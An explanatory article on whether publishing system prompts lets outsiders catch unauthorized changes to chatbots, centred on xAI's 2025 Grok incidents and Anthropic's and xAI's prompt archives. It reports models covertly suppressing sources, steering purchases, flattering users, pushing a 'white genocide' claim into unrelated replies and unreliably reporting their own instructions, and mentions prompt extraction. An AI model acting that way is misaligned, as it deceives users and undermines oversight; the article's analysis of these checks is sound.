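# Publishing system prompts as an external check on unauthorized changes to AI models

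## System prompts and what publishing them is meant to check

A system prompt is the set of instructions a developer gives an AI language model before the user's first message. It typically gives the model a name and a manner of speaking, describes the tools it can use, and sets rules for sensitive subjects. These instructions apply to everyone who uses a chat product, but most people never see them. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products and noted that companies rarely disclose them to the public or to regulators.

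A few developers publish their system prompts. Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it would log changes to the default prompts of its Claude models, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. xAI began publishing the prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after it blamed an unauthorized edit for Grok's remarks about "white genocide". An *unauthorized change* is one that someone makes without the approval the developer's own rules require. Publication is meant to let people outside the company notice such a change and perhaps test the company's account of it. How well it can do this depends first on how the text reaches the model.

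### How the text reaches the model

A language model continues text. It has no separate input for instructions, so it receives the developer's words and the user's words as one sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, gives an example. In the system message, the developer tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate. The user then asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Software puts a marker before each message to show whose it is, joins the two messages, adds a marker that opens the model's turn, and converts the whole into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes as numbers. The model continues from there and explains that helicopters are not food. It answers in pirate dialect because of the system message, though the user never asked for that style.

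Neumann, Sargeant and Singh explain in *Prompt Governance?* (2026) that the system message carries more weight than the user's because developers train models to rank it higher. But their review of 287 papers includes experiments in which models broke explicit system-level rules or followed a lower-ranked instruction more reliably than a higher-ranked one. A published prompt is therefore good evidence of what the developer asked for, but weaker evidence of what the model will do.

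This joining happens on computers that the developer controls, and the user sees only a question and an answer. The *served prompt* is all the developer's text that reaches the model in a given conversation, whether or not anyone has published it. The *published prompt* is the version that the developer makes public. Even an honest developer's two texts will differ a little, because the stored version is often a *prompt template*, with blanks that software fills in when a conversation starts. An earlier version of Anthropic's *System prompts*, the page that introduces the company's archive, gave the current date as an example of what the prompt supplies. Programmers can also reach a model through its *API*, an interface outside the developer's chat product, where they write their own system prompts. Anthropic's published prompt updates do not apply to the API.

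The *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds to any text, including its system prompt. Producing new weights requires more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one stage of this, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The same post shows how much faster a developer can change a system prompt. In April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and reinforced their doubts and anger. Late on a Sunday night, the company edited ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the effect. Restoring the previous model, which OpenAI began the next day, took about 24 hours, even though the company already had its weights.

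### What one sentence can change

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant with ten million users. At 2 p.m., an employee with access to the system prompt adds a sentence: "When users ask about home insurance, present Fenwick Mutual as the safest choice." The software includes the new sentence in every conversation started after that. Within minutes, users in different countries who asked quite different questions are reading good things about Fenwick Mutual. The change involved no training, and the model's weights are the same as before. If the employee deletes the sentence at 6 p.m., the assistant goes back to its old answers, and the users who read the altered ones have no way to find out why they got them.

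Larch is invented, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured something close to it in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the titles to be "sponsored". When a chatbot listed the sponsored titles first and described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one. When the researchers kept the same interface but instructed the chatbot to steer people towards those titles, 61.2% chose one. Only 22.3% of this second group reported noticing any bias. The result held across five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single-purpose shopping assistant is a favourable setting for this kind of steering, and a stray sentence in a long general-purpose prompt might well have less effect.

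A prompt can also shift answers without telling the model to favour anything. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) asked in *Position is Power* whether a fact about the user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's own message. They tested six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of three companies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B. In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of 50 demographic groups, such as Christians, socialists and union leaders, for a reader who belonged to one of the same 50 groups. Either the system prompt ("You are talking to…") or the user's message ("I am…") identified the reader's group.

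A sentiment classifier, a smaller model that estimates how negative a passage is, then scored the descriptions. Write s(i, j) for the negativity of the description of group j for reader i. For each group the researchers took the gap between its harshest and its mildest portrait:

B(j) = max over i of s(i, j) − min over i of s(i, j)

They averaged these gaps over all the groups. A high average means that what the model writes about a group depends heavily on who is supposed to be reading. Identifying the reader in the system prompt rather than the user's message raised the average by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.227 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.127 for GPT-4o and 0.062 for Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. For GPT-4o mini the difference was negligible (−0.003). For example, when the system prompt identified the reader as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "lack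 the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the user's message gave the same information, the model wrote blandly that centrists draw on ideas from both sides.

In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios about scarce resources, such as organs for transplant. The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the one the same model gave when it had no information about the user. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. For every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, five of the six tested, explicitly stating the user's identity shifted the rankings further from that baseline when the statement was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

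The study is a less clean test of position alone than its title suggests. The system-prompt version also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity, so some of the gap may come from that extra instruction. This hardly matters for anyone worried about unauthorized edits, because two sentences in the system prompt changed what the model wrote about whole groups of people, even though neither asked it to disparage anyone.

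### What the check depends on

Now let Larch publish its system prompt. Outsiders will catch the Fenwick sentence, and recognise it for what it is, only if all of the following hold:

1. The published prompt is complete.
2. It matches the served prompt.
3. The developer updates it promptly.
4. Somebody reads it.
5. That reader can tell an authorized change from an unauthorized one.

At least one developer's published prompts are incomplete by its own account. The current version of Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the archive contains one version of the core prompt for current models, which the company uses in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use versions it does not publish. The missing text may be long. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five published Claude prompts with leaked copies for the same models.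 The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, with instructions about tools making up most of the longer texts. Such leaks often come from *prompt extraction*, getting a model to reveal its system prompt through conversation, and the researchers could not verify the ones they used. If the leaks are roughly right, an employee could put the Fenwick sentence anywhere in some 17,000 unpublished words without changing the public text.

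Users mostly have to trust that the published prompt matches the one being served. They can try to extract the served prompt themselves, but some developers instruct their models to keep it confidential, and a model's answers about a prompt it has been told to conceal are unreliable, as Neumann and colleagues pointed out in *Position is Power*. Stronger evidence would have to come from the hardware running the model, for instance through *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software and data it is running.

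Published prompts need frequent updates because an edit can be short-lived. The Fenwick sentence was in place for four hours. If Larch refreshes its public copy once a month, the sentence never appears there, even though nobody at Larch has lied. Disclosure rules have so far done little to address this. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for developers of the most advanced models to give evaluators the system prompt. It does not require version numbers or a log of changes, as Neumann and colleagues observe in *Prompt Governance?*.

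Someone also has to read the published prompts. Patsakis and colleagues found that successive versions of the prompts they tracked replaced thousands of words per release, so a reader could easily miss one sentence about insurance.

The last condition on the list is the hardest, because the text of a prompt doesn't show whether anyone approved it. Larch's management might have signed a sponsorship deal with Fenwick Mutual and ordered the sentence itself. In the audit by Lin and colleagues, roughly 40% of the 88 products had at least one instruction that worked against users' interests, and one prompt told the model never to say that it was an AI. Presumably companies added most of those instructions through their normal processes. An objectionable sentence is therefore poor evidence of an unauthorized edit, and even a harmless-looking one may be unauthorized. A reader can object to either,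 but to call a change unauthorized, the reader has to know what the company's rules were and whether anyone followed them.

The check works only if all five conditions hold, so moderate weaknesses add up. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the check would work about six times in ten. But the conditions are unlikely to be independent, since a company that wants to hide a change can both leave it out of the published prompt and serve a different text. An employee acting alone may be unable to do either if the company's software publishes whatever it serves. The check therefore looks considerably more promising against a lone employee than against the company.

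### What changed, what is in use, and who did it

Arguments about a suspicious prompt tend to mix up three questions: what changed, whether the published text is the one in use, and who made the change. Each question needs different evidence, and a public archive helps much more with the first than with the other two.

Readers need a *revision history*, the dated sequence of versions of a published prompt, to see what changed. xAI keeps Grok's in Git, a program for tracking changes to files. Each recorded change, or *commit*, has an identifier, a date, a name and usually a short note. A *diff* compares two versions and shows which lines were added or removed. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces several diffs of Grok's prompt from July 2025. A commit of 9 July deleted a line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they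 were well substantiated. A commit of 12 July added a line that permitted politically incorrect responses on the same condition. Each diff shows only one of these changes, so readers need the history to see that much the same instruction was removed and restored within three days.

When a company doesn't publish its system prompts, outsiders sometimes compare leaked copies. During the GPT-4o episode, the programmer Simon Willison obtained copies of ChatGPT's system prompt from before and after OpenAI's Sunday-night edit. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025), he compared the two and attributed the flattery to the older prompt, which told the model to adapt to the user's tone. Three days later, OpenAI gave a different explanation. Its early assessment was that several training changes had together caused the problem, including a new reward signal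 based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Willison's comparison revealed a real change to the prompt, and that change did help, but the larger change was in the model's weights, which comparing prompts could not have shown.

A diff also doesn't show which text the servers are sending. Larch could date and explain every commit in its public history while its assistant ran on a different prompt. Checking for this requires evidence from the running system to compare with the published prompt.

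It is even harder for outsiders to establish who made a change. The name on a commit belongs to whoever recorded the change in the public copy, which may be a colleague or an automated program that copied the file hours after someone else edited the served prompt. The company holds the records that would identify the editor, such as access logs and approvals. xAI's explanation of the May 2025 incident was a claim about who made a change, and outsiders could neither confirm nor refute it from the prompts that xAI began to publish afterwards.

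## The Grok prompt changes of February and May 2025

By May 2025, xAI had twice told the public that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without approval. The company began publishing its prompts only after the second incident, so outsiders had no revision history and learned of both changes from Grok's replies. In February, users found the new instruction by asking Grok how it had arrived at an answer. In May, the replies became so strange that people looked for a cause.

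### February 2025: an instruction about Musk and Trump

xAI, which Elon Musk founded, released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and the model soon embarrassed its owner. Users shared screenshots in which Grok said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, called this a terrible failure and said the company had patched it, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

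Users also asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, the social network that Musk owns. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that when some users asked for its "thought process", Grok wrote that it had explicit instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Such an instruction is hard to detect from answers alone, since users who didn't ask about Grok's reasoning would have seen no sign that it had ignored some sources.

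Babuschkin responded on X on 23 February, confirming the change and blaming an employee who had thought it would help and had deployed it without asking anyone at the company. He didn't name the employee, but wrote that they had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". By his account, xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out, and Musk was not involved at any point. He also wrote that "the system is working as it should" and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open.

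"Open" meant only that xAI did not try to stop Grok from revealing its prompt. Babuschkin explained in another post, which Willison quotes in *14 posts tagged “grok”*, that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". That post had been deleted by July 2025, but a screenshot survived. Users kept copies of the prompts they found. One, which phrawzty (2025) recorded on 27 April in *Grok (x.ai) prompt*, introduces the model as Grok 3 and lists its tools.

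An unprotected prompt has no revision history, and the model may copy it inaccurately when a user asks for it. But an accurate copy shows the user the prompt actually in use, which may differ from a published file.

Users did catch the February edit, which supports Babuschkin's point, but removing the edit may not have undone its effects. When Nolan's outlet, Fortune, asked Grok the question around 24 February, Grok answered frankly that Musk amplifies disinformation, but added that he was "not the top dog". The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that Grok's answers about the two men stayed softer after the reversal. In tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed.

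The Decoder suspected that xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. That is possible, but a few softer answers are weak evidence of a hidden control, because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts and with the web pages it finds. When someone asked xAI to be more open about any such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, a report on the May incident, dates the earlier one to February 2024. This must be a slip, since Babuschkin's posts and Nolan's report both date from February 2025.

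### 14 May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

The second incident involved the Grok bot on X, which replies publicly when someone tags it in a post. The incident concerned the claim that white farmers in South Africa are victims of a genocide. Musk had promoted this claim, and a few days earlier Trump had used it to defend admitting a group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. Czopek, of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no evidence that South Africa had organised such killings.

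Grok had just contradicted a version of the claim. On 13 May, Musk shared a post about rows of white crosses beside a South African street, each supposedly standing for a murdered white farmer. Users asked Grok whether this was true, and it answered that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* pointed to the timing but acknowledged that there was no proof Musk was involved in what followed.

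According to xAI, someone changed Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Grok then began to bring up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Fortune (2025) reported that when one user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered correctly enough (twice since 2020) and then went straight on to "white genocide". Asked to confirm the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, it didn't mention baseball at all. Other users got similar replies to questions about a picture of a dog and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, a wrestling match. When people complained that a reply was off topic, Grok would apologise and then bring up South Africa again.

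According to The Decoder, Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at The New York Times, first documented the pattern. Reporters at Gizmodo and CNBC then confirmed it independently, which ruled out faked screenshots and a quirk of one person's account. So many people asking unrelated questions on the same day were very unlikely to have all steered Grok to the same subject, so the cause had to be something their conversations shared.

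The replies alone couldn't show whether the change was to the system prompt, the weights or some other part of the software. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours. That made the prompt a more likely cause than the weights, which take longer to change.

Platformer also reported that many of the replies had been deleted. Outsiders therefore had to rely largely on screenshots and on what Grok had written about its instructions during the episode.

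### Why Grok's own account is weak evidence

Grok wrote in a reply to one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address "white genocide", according to *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*. Futurism's *Grok AI Went Off the Rails After Someone Tampered With Its Code* (2025) recounts an exchange with Zeynep Tufekci, a professor and New York Times columnist, in which Grok wrote that it had instructions to accept the genocide as real and to treat the anti-apartheid song "Kill the Boer" as racially motivated. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the most detailed wording. In that version, the prompt instructed Grok to accept the narrative as real and to "ensure this perspective is reflected in your responses, even if the query is unrelated".

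These answers are some evidence of Grok's instructions, since a model can copy from its system prompt and the instruction Grok revealed in February was real. But a model can also invent a plausible instruction that looks just like a copied one, which is why the DeepLearning.AI article calls Grok an unreliable reporter.

The way people questioned Grok made it more likely that its answers were made up. Using several accounts, CNBC's reporters got Grok to discuss its instructions, in part by asking the leading question "Did someone program Grok to discuss 'white genocide' specifically?" Grok could also draw on what other people were writing about it. NBC News' *Musk's xAI says Grok's 'white genocide' posts resulted from an unauthorized change* (2025), which carries CNBC's reporting, describes answers in which Grok referred to X posts and press coverage of its own behaviour. Grok replied that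 the circumstances suggested "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". Someone who had read the same coverage could have guessed this without seeing the prompt.

Grok's answers about the incident also changed from day to day. By Thursday morning, its answer to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote "white genocide" or similar conspiracies. After xAI issued its explanation, Grok wrote that "some rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts, as VentureBeat reported. On Friday, it answered a question about Musk's role by repeating xAI's explanation, including the promised monitoring team, according to Raw Story.

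Grok's denial on Thursday may have been true. A model answers from the prompt it has been given for that conversation and has no record of the one it received the day before. If xAI had already restored the old prompt, Grok could correctly report that its prompt contained no such instruction, but this wouldn't show what had happened on Wednesday. Friday's answer agreed with xAI's account, but Grok was apparently repeating that account, so the answer doesn't count as a second source. When a Rolling Stone writer asked whether the rogue employee was Musk, Grok "highly doubt[ed]" it. That reply isn't independent evidence either, because system prompts don't normally identify who edited them.

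The evidence would have been stronger if several users had asked neutral questions in fresh conversations, with web search turned off, and received the same long passage word for word. Users had only a few hours to collect such evidence. The surviving versions agree on the central point, that Grok had to accept the genocide as real, but once screenshots were circulating on X, Grok could have drawn its later answers from earlier ones.

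The claimed wording also doesn't fit the replies very well. An order to bring up the subject "even if the query is unrelated" would explain the answers about baseball. But many replies called the claim "highly debated" and cited court rulings against it, which doesn't fit an order to accept it as real. Grok may have followed only part of the instruction, since one of its replies mentioned a conflict with its design to give truthful, evidence-based answers. Or the real instruction may have been narrower. Some users on X and Bluesky guessed that somebody had tried to adjust Grok's answers about South Africa and that the change had caused the model to mention the subject everywhere. In that case, the change would have been a clumsy attempt to alter the answer to one question rather than an attempt to push the topic on everyone.

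### xAI's explanation and promises

xAI posted its explanation on the evening of Thursday 15 May, after ignoring reporters' questions for more than a day. It attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had violated the company's policies and values, xAI wrote, and whoever made it had got around the existing review process for prompt edits. The company said it had carried out a thorough investigation.

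xAI's statement confirmed that there had been an instruction on a political topic, but it did not confirm the wording Grok had given. The company said when the change began but not when it ended, who made it, or how that person avoided review. Gizmodo noticed that xAI also never directly said an employee was responsible. It came closest when it promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. Many news reports, and Grok itself, still attributed the employee explanation to xAI.

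xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change and comment on it. TechCrunch's *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* (2025) reported that a log of changes would accompany them. The company would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

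Of these measures, only the extra checks could stop an edit before it reached users. The monitoring team would probably have spotted the May replies quickly, since ordinary users did. It might well have missed the February edit, because an answer that leaves out Musk and Trump doesn't look like a malfunction. Publication is better suited to catching that kind of edit, because a line telling Grok to ignore certain sources is easy to notice in a prompt even when its effect on any one answer is hard to see.

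The person who changed the prompt in May had already bypassed review, and might have bypassed a separate publishing step just as easily. Readers of a public repository would then have seen a normal prompt that Wednesday. They could have concluded that either the public copy was wrong or something else had caused Grok's behavior, but they would not have learned what the instruction was.

Futurism pointed out that no regulation then required xAI to keep these promises, and TechCrunch noted that the company had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework earlier that month.

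### The text that is still missing

xAI appears never to have released the altered May prompt. According to The Decoder, the company restored the previous version and then began to publish. The repository, which xAI describes as containing prompts for both its chat assistant and the bot on X, therefore started with prompts from which the disputed instruction was already gone. heise examined the published files and found mostly technical directions, with no evidence of political influence. That description is a little too generous, since TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported a line telling Grok that it is "extremely skeptical", and a line like that can affect what a model says about politics. Neither outlet reported finding the May instruction.

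Publishing the restored prompt showed people what xAI wanted Grok to do from then on, but they also needed the altered text to establish what had changed on 14 May. xAI could have released that text without naming anyone. After Grok's next major failure, in July 2025, the company did quote the prompt lines it blamed.

The missing text also leaves it unclear whether the same unauthorized change caused another reply. On 15 May, Grok wrote that it was sceptical of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The evidence for that figure is overwhelming. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, xAI attributed the reply to that change, but The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. Headlines in Czopek's list of sources attribute the explanation, a "programming error", to Grok.

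The Decoder thought a connection was possible because the altered prompt had reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general. Its evidence was an image Tufekci had shared, which showed Grok's own version of the temporary prompt.

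## What Anthropic, xAI and others publish

Anthropic had been publishing Claude's system prompts for almost nine months when xAI put its own on GitHub in May 2025. Anthropic posts its prompts as dated documentation, while xAI posted the template files that its software uses to build prompts. Most of their competitors publish neither for their chat products, although several have agreed to show their prompts to a regulator.

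### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic's archive opened in August 2024 with the prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, wrote on 26 August that all three prompts were dated 12 July 2024. An entry's date therefore isn't necessarily the day Anthropic posted it, so readers can't tell from the date alone how long Anthropic took to publish a prompt.

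The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, lists how many system prompt versions Anthropic has published for each of 13 Claude models. The total was 25 by early June 2026, slightly more than one a month. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the most, with four. Seven models have only one, so Anthropic either did not change those prompts or did not publish the changes.

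Some revisions affect several models at once. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 telling each model that it does not need to apologise to people who insult it. A few days later, Willison found the same passage in the prompt for the new Claude Opus 4.5.

As late as April 2026 the archive was a single page, which was better for finding the current prompt than for seeing what had changed. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) described having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, split the page into one file per model and build a Git history from the files so that he could produce diffs. He gave the commits fake dates to match the dates on the prompts. Git accepts any date that the person recording a change supplies, so a commit date proves little by itself.

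By October 2026 Anthropic had given each model its own page, which makes it easier to follow one model's prompt over time, but readers comparing two models still have to put the texts side by side. The reason for a change can be harder to find than the change itself. Willison's diff showed that Anthropic had dropped an instruction to avoid words such as "genuinely" and "honestly", and he could only presume that the newer model no longer overused them.

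The archive covers Claude's web interface and mobile apps. In late November 2026 Anthropic also listed the desktop apps. The archive does not cover the API. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, presumes this is because Anthropic adds no system prompt of its own there, but notes that the company does not say so explicitly.

### xAI's repository

xAI's files are templates in Jinja, a language for writing text with blanks and conditions. The AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay written soon after the release, reproduces the opening of one of them. After introducing the model as Grok 3, the file lists its tools. A condition surrounds the line about searching the web and X, so that the software leaves the line out when search is off. Another condition controls a passage about remembering past conversations.

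A template like xAI's shows readers how prompts differ between users, whereas Anthropic's readers see only one version and have to trust the company about the others. But xAI's readers have to assemble the final text themselves, and they can't tell which settings applied to a particular conversation.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed prompts for Grok 3, for Grok 4 on xAI's website and on X, for the Grok bot on X, and for the "Grok Explain" feature on X. The repository also held text that xAI inserts before programmers' own instructions when they use Grok through the API. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page in an index of public code, also lists a prompt for summarising the results of DeepSearch, Grok's research feature.

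xAI released all of this under the GNU Affero General Public License. Anyone may copy and adapt the prompts, but people who distribute an adapted version, or run it as an online service, have to share it on the same terms.

For a time, xAI used the repository to explain its fixes. In July 2025 it announced a change to Grok 4's prompt because the model was searching for Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, and it pointed readers to the changes on GitHub. Willison found a commit with a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". He also found a commit about how Grok should answer questions about its identity, and xAI later added three words to that instruction. An archive containing only the prompt for each new model would not have shown such small changes.

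However, xAI updated the public copy manually, according to Willison. He called this process clearly inadequate because the company had just blamed a harmful episode on prompt text that had never appeared in the repository. He urged xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

Observers disagreed about whether xAI was still publishing in 2026. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with regular releases, and in March 2026 Chan still counted it among the developers that provide their prompts. A month later Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. He knew about xAI's repository, so presumably he no longer counted it or didn't consider xAI a major lab.

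The dates support Willison. The Institute's 2026 edition repeats the sentence about regular releases but dates the last update to December 2025. SourcePulse's record from the end of May 2026 likewise shows the latest commit as six months old. The Institute's list of what the repository covers had not changed since November, and Grok 4 was the newest model on it.

People had opened three new issues, GitHub's term for public comments and reports, in the preceding month, but SourcePulse rated xAI's responsiveness as "inactive". The repository is best treated as an archive of what xAI chose to publish in 2025. Its last known update was in December 2025, and it may not match the prompts Grok receives now.

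### Other developers

The Institute considers a company fully transparent if it releases the exact prompts in use, keeps their version histories and explains the main design decisions. It found that seven of the nine companies disclosed none of this. The table gives its findings as of 3 June 2026, and also shows whether each company publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave and whether it has signed the EU's code of practice.

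| Developer | System prompts for chat products | Behaviour specification | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dated versions since July 2024 | Published | Signed |
| xAI | Repository, last updated December 2025 | None | Signed the safety and security chapter |
| OpenAI | None | Published | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | None | None | Signed |
| Meta | None | Promised | Declined |
| Mistral | None | None | Signed |
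| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | None | None | No public position |

OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, a rule book of about 28,000 words. A reader who obtains a suspicious prompt can check whether it fits the company's declared rules. But the Model Spec can't replace a record of prompts, because it wouldn't change if someone at OpenAI changed a system prompt to recommend a particular insurer.

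OpenAI doesn't always guard its prompts closely, however. When it introduced a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it said the feature ran on custom system instructions it had written with teachers. It described the instructions' aims but, as far as Willison reported, did not post their text. Willison asked ChatGPT for them in several ways, got the same text each time, and concluded that he probably had the real prompt. This provides some check, but it depends on one person thinking to ask, and it leaves no official version to compare with the next one.

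Coding tools are a partial exception. Many run on the user's computer, and several developers publish the source code, including the prompts. The instructions for OpenAI's Codex are public, and in April 2026 Willison quoted a line from them that forbids the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they are clearly relevant. Mistral publishes the code of its Vibe tool, with the main prompts in separate text files. Willison also listed Kimi CLI, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, as open source.

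Anthropic, by contrast, publishes Claude's chat prompts, but Claude Code was closed source when Willison surveyed these tools in December 2025, and he had earlier had to intercept its prompt to read it. A developer's openness about one product is therefore a poor guide to its openness about another. Developers may publish their coding tools' prompts more because determined users could read them anyway than because of a general commitment to transparency. An edit would do the most damage in the chat products, which far more people use.

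Publishing prompts doesn't guarantee a good reputation. In the Institute's broader information-sharing category, which has ten indicators, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B− without publishing any chat prompts, while xAI, which does publish chat prompts, received a D.

### Arguments for and against publishing

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters concerned about superintelligent AI, argues for making system prompts public. It says the prompt is the easiest place for an impatient executive or a rogue employee to bias a chatbot, because it can be edited quickly. If the prompt is public, the group argues, they can't do this "without everyone knowing and judging them appropriately".

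This claim is too strong when someone has already got around the company's review process, as happened in May 2025. The argument works better against the company's own management. An executive who wants the chatbot to favour an advertiser can publish the instruction and take the criticism, or hide it and make a questionable decision dishonest as well. The essay gives the hypothetical example of ChatGPT recommending a brand of antidepressant to people who say they are sad. Many companies that would try something like that if they never had to mention it might reconsider if they had to deny it.

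Published prompts are also useful when nobody has tampered with anything. Willison compared them to documentation that the developers never thought to write. In 2024, for example, Claude's prompt told the model to act as though it could not recognise faces, which explained a refusal that users might have taken for a technical limit. The instruction made Willison wonder whether the same model would handle faces better through the API. The Future of Life Institute argues that outside experts struggle to verify safety claims or replicate results when they don't know what instructions the model had.

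Some passages deserve scrutiny because the developer has a stake in the subject. In August 2026 Willison quoted a notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt about the US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two of its models that June. The notice tells Claude to confirm what happened and give a fair account without offering personal opinions, and it points Claude to Anthropic's statement for anything further. These instructions look reasonable, but Anthropic was a party to the events, and readers can judge the wording only if they can see it.

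One objection is that a company could publish a harmless prompt and serve a different one. The AI Futures Project replies that corporate law already deals with such lies. It argues that most companies don't misstate the calories in their food or the emissions of their cars, because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish explicit lies more harshly than silence. The group would also add legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, to encourage employees to report secret prompts. The comparison with cars is only partly reassuring, because the threat of punishment matters most when someone can find out the truth. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that cheated emissions tests, and the deception came to light after outsiders measured the exhaust on the road.

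The same reply raises the problem of legal exposure. If the law punishes false statements more than silence, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to publish nothing. A company that promises an up-to-date archive risks liability whenever an engineer changes a prompt and forgets to post it, a risk that a competitor avoids by promising nothing. The company could reduce this risk by stating exactly which products and versions the archive covers, as Anthropic now does in part. A legal duty to publish would go further, because publishing nothing would no longer be the safe choice. The AI Futures Project favours such a duty, and suggests that a rule in any one large market would in practice make companies publish everywhere.

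Developers might also worry that competitors will copy their prompts. A good prompt takes work, and in the study-mode example it was most of the product. But secrecy offers limited protection, because users extract prompts and share them. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, includes what it presents as the instructions for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.2, which is newer than any model the Institute lists for xAI's own repository. Secrecy therefore hinders the public more than it hinders competitors, because a competitor can get ideas from an imperfect copy, while someone checking whether a prompt really contained a particular sentence needs an accurate one.

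A more serious worry is that people can evade a rule more easily when they know its exact wording. For example, Claude Opus 4.7's prompt lets the model decline when people demand a one-word answer about a contested public figure, a common way of producing an embarrassing screenshot. Someone who has read this can try a request that the wording doesn't cover. For most such rules the harm is small, and leaks weaken the secrecy anyway. The harm could be large if the instruction itself contains dangerous information, such as the AI Futures Project's example of a list of little-known bomb-making methods that a model must never mention. The project would let companies black out such passages if they explain why and have outside experts confirm that nothing else was hidden.

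The outside confirmation is essential because a blacked-out passage would otherwise be the obvious place for the company to hide an instruction. The experts would also have to check the passage again after every edit.

The AI Futures Project concedes that prompts are only part of the problem. A company patiently trying to influence public opinion could train a bias into the model, where it would be subtler and wouldn't appear in any prompt. The group therefore wants developers to publish their behaviour specifications too. Publishing them would reveal an objectionable goal written into the specification, but not training that departed from it. Publishing the prompt is the more direct defence against hasty edits like those in xAI's incidents.

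### Disclosure to governments

Existing rules mostly have developers disclose system prompts to officials rather than the public. Under Measure 7.1 of the EU's code of practice, a developer that has signed the safety and security chapter must describe how it intends its model to behave and include "the system prompt". This description is part of a Model Report that the developer sends to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI. The requirement applies to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, a category that includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

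OpenAI and Google DeepMind have therefore agreed to give the AI Office something they don't give the public. Meta has not signed the code. According to Chan, developers that haven't signed are still expected to show how they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's.

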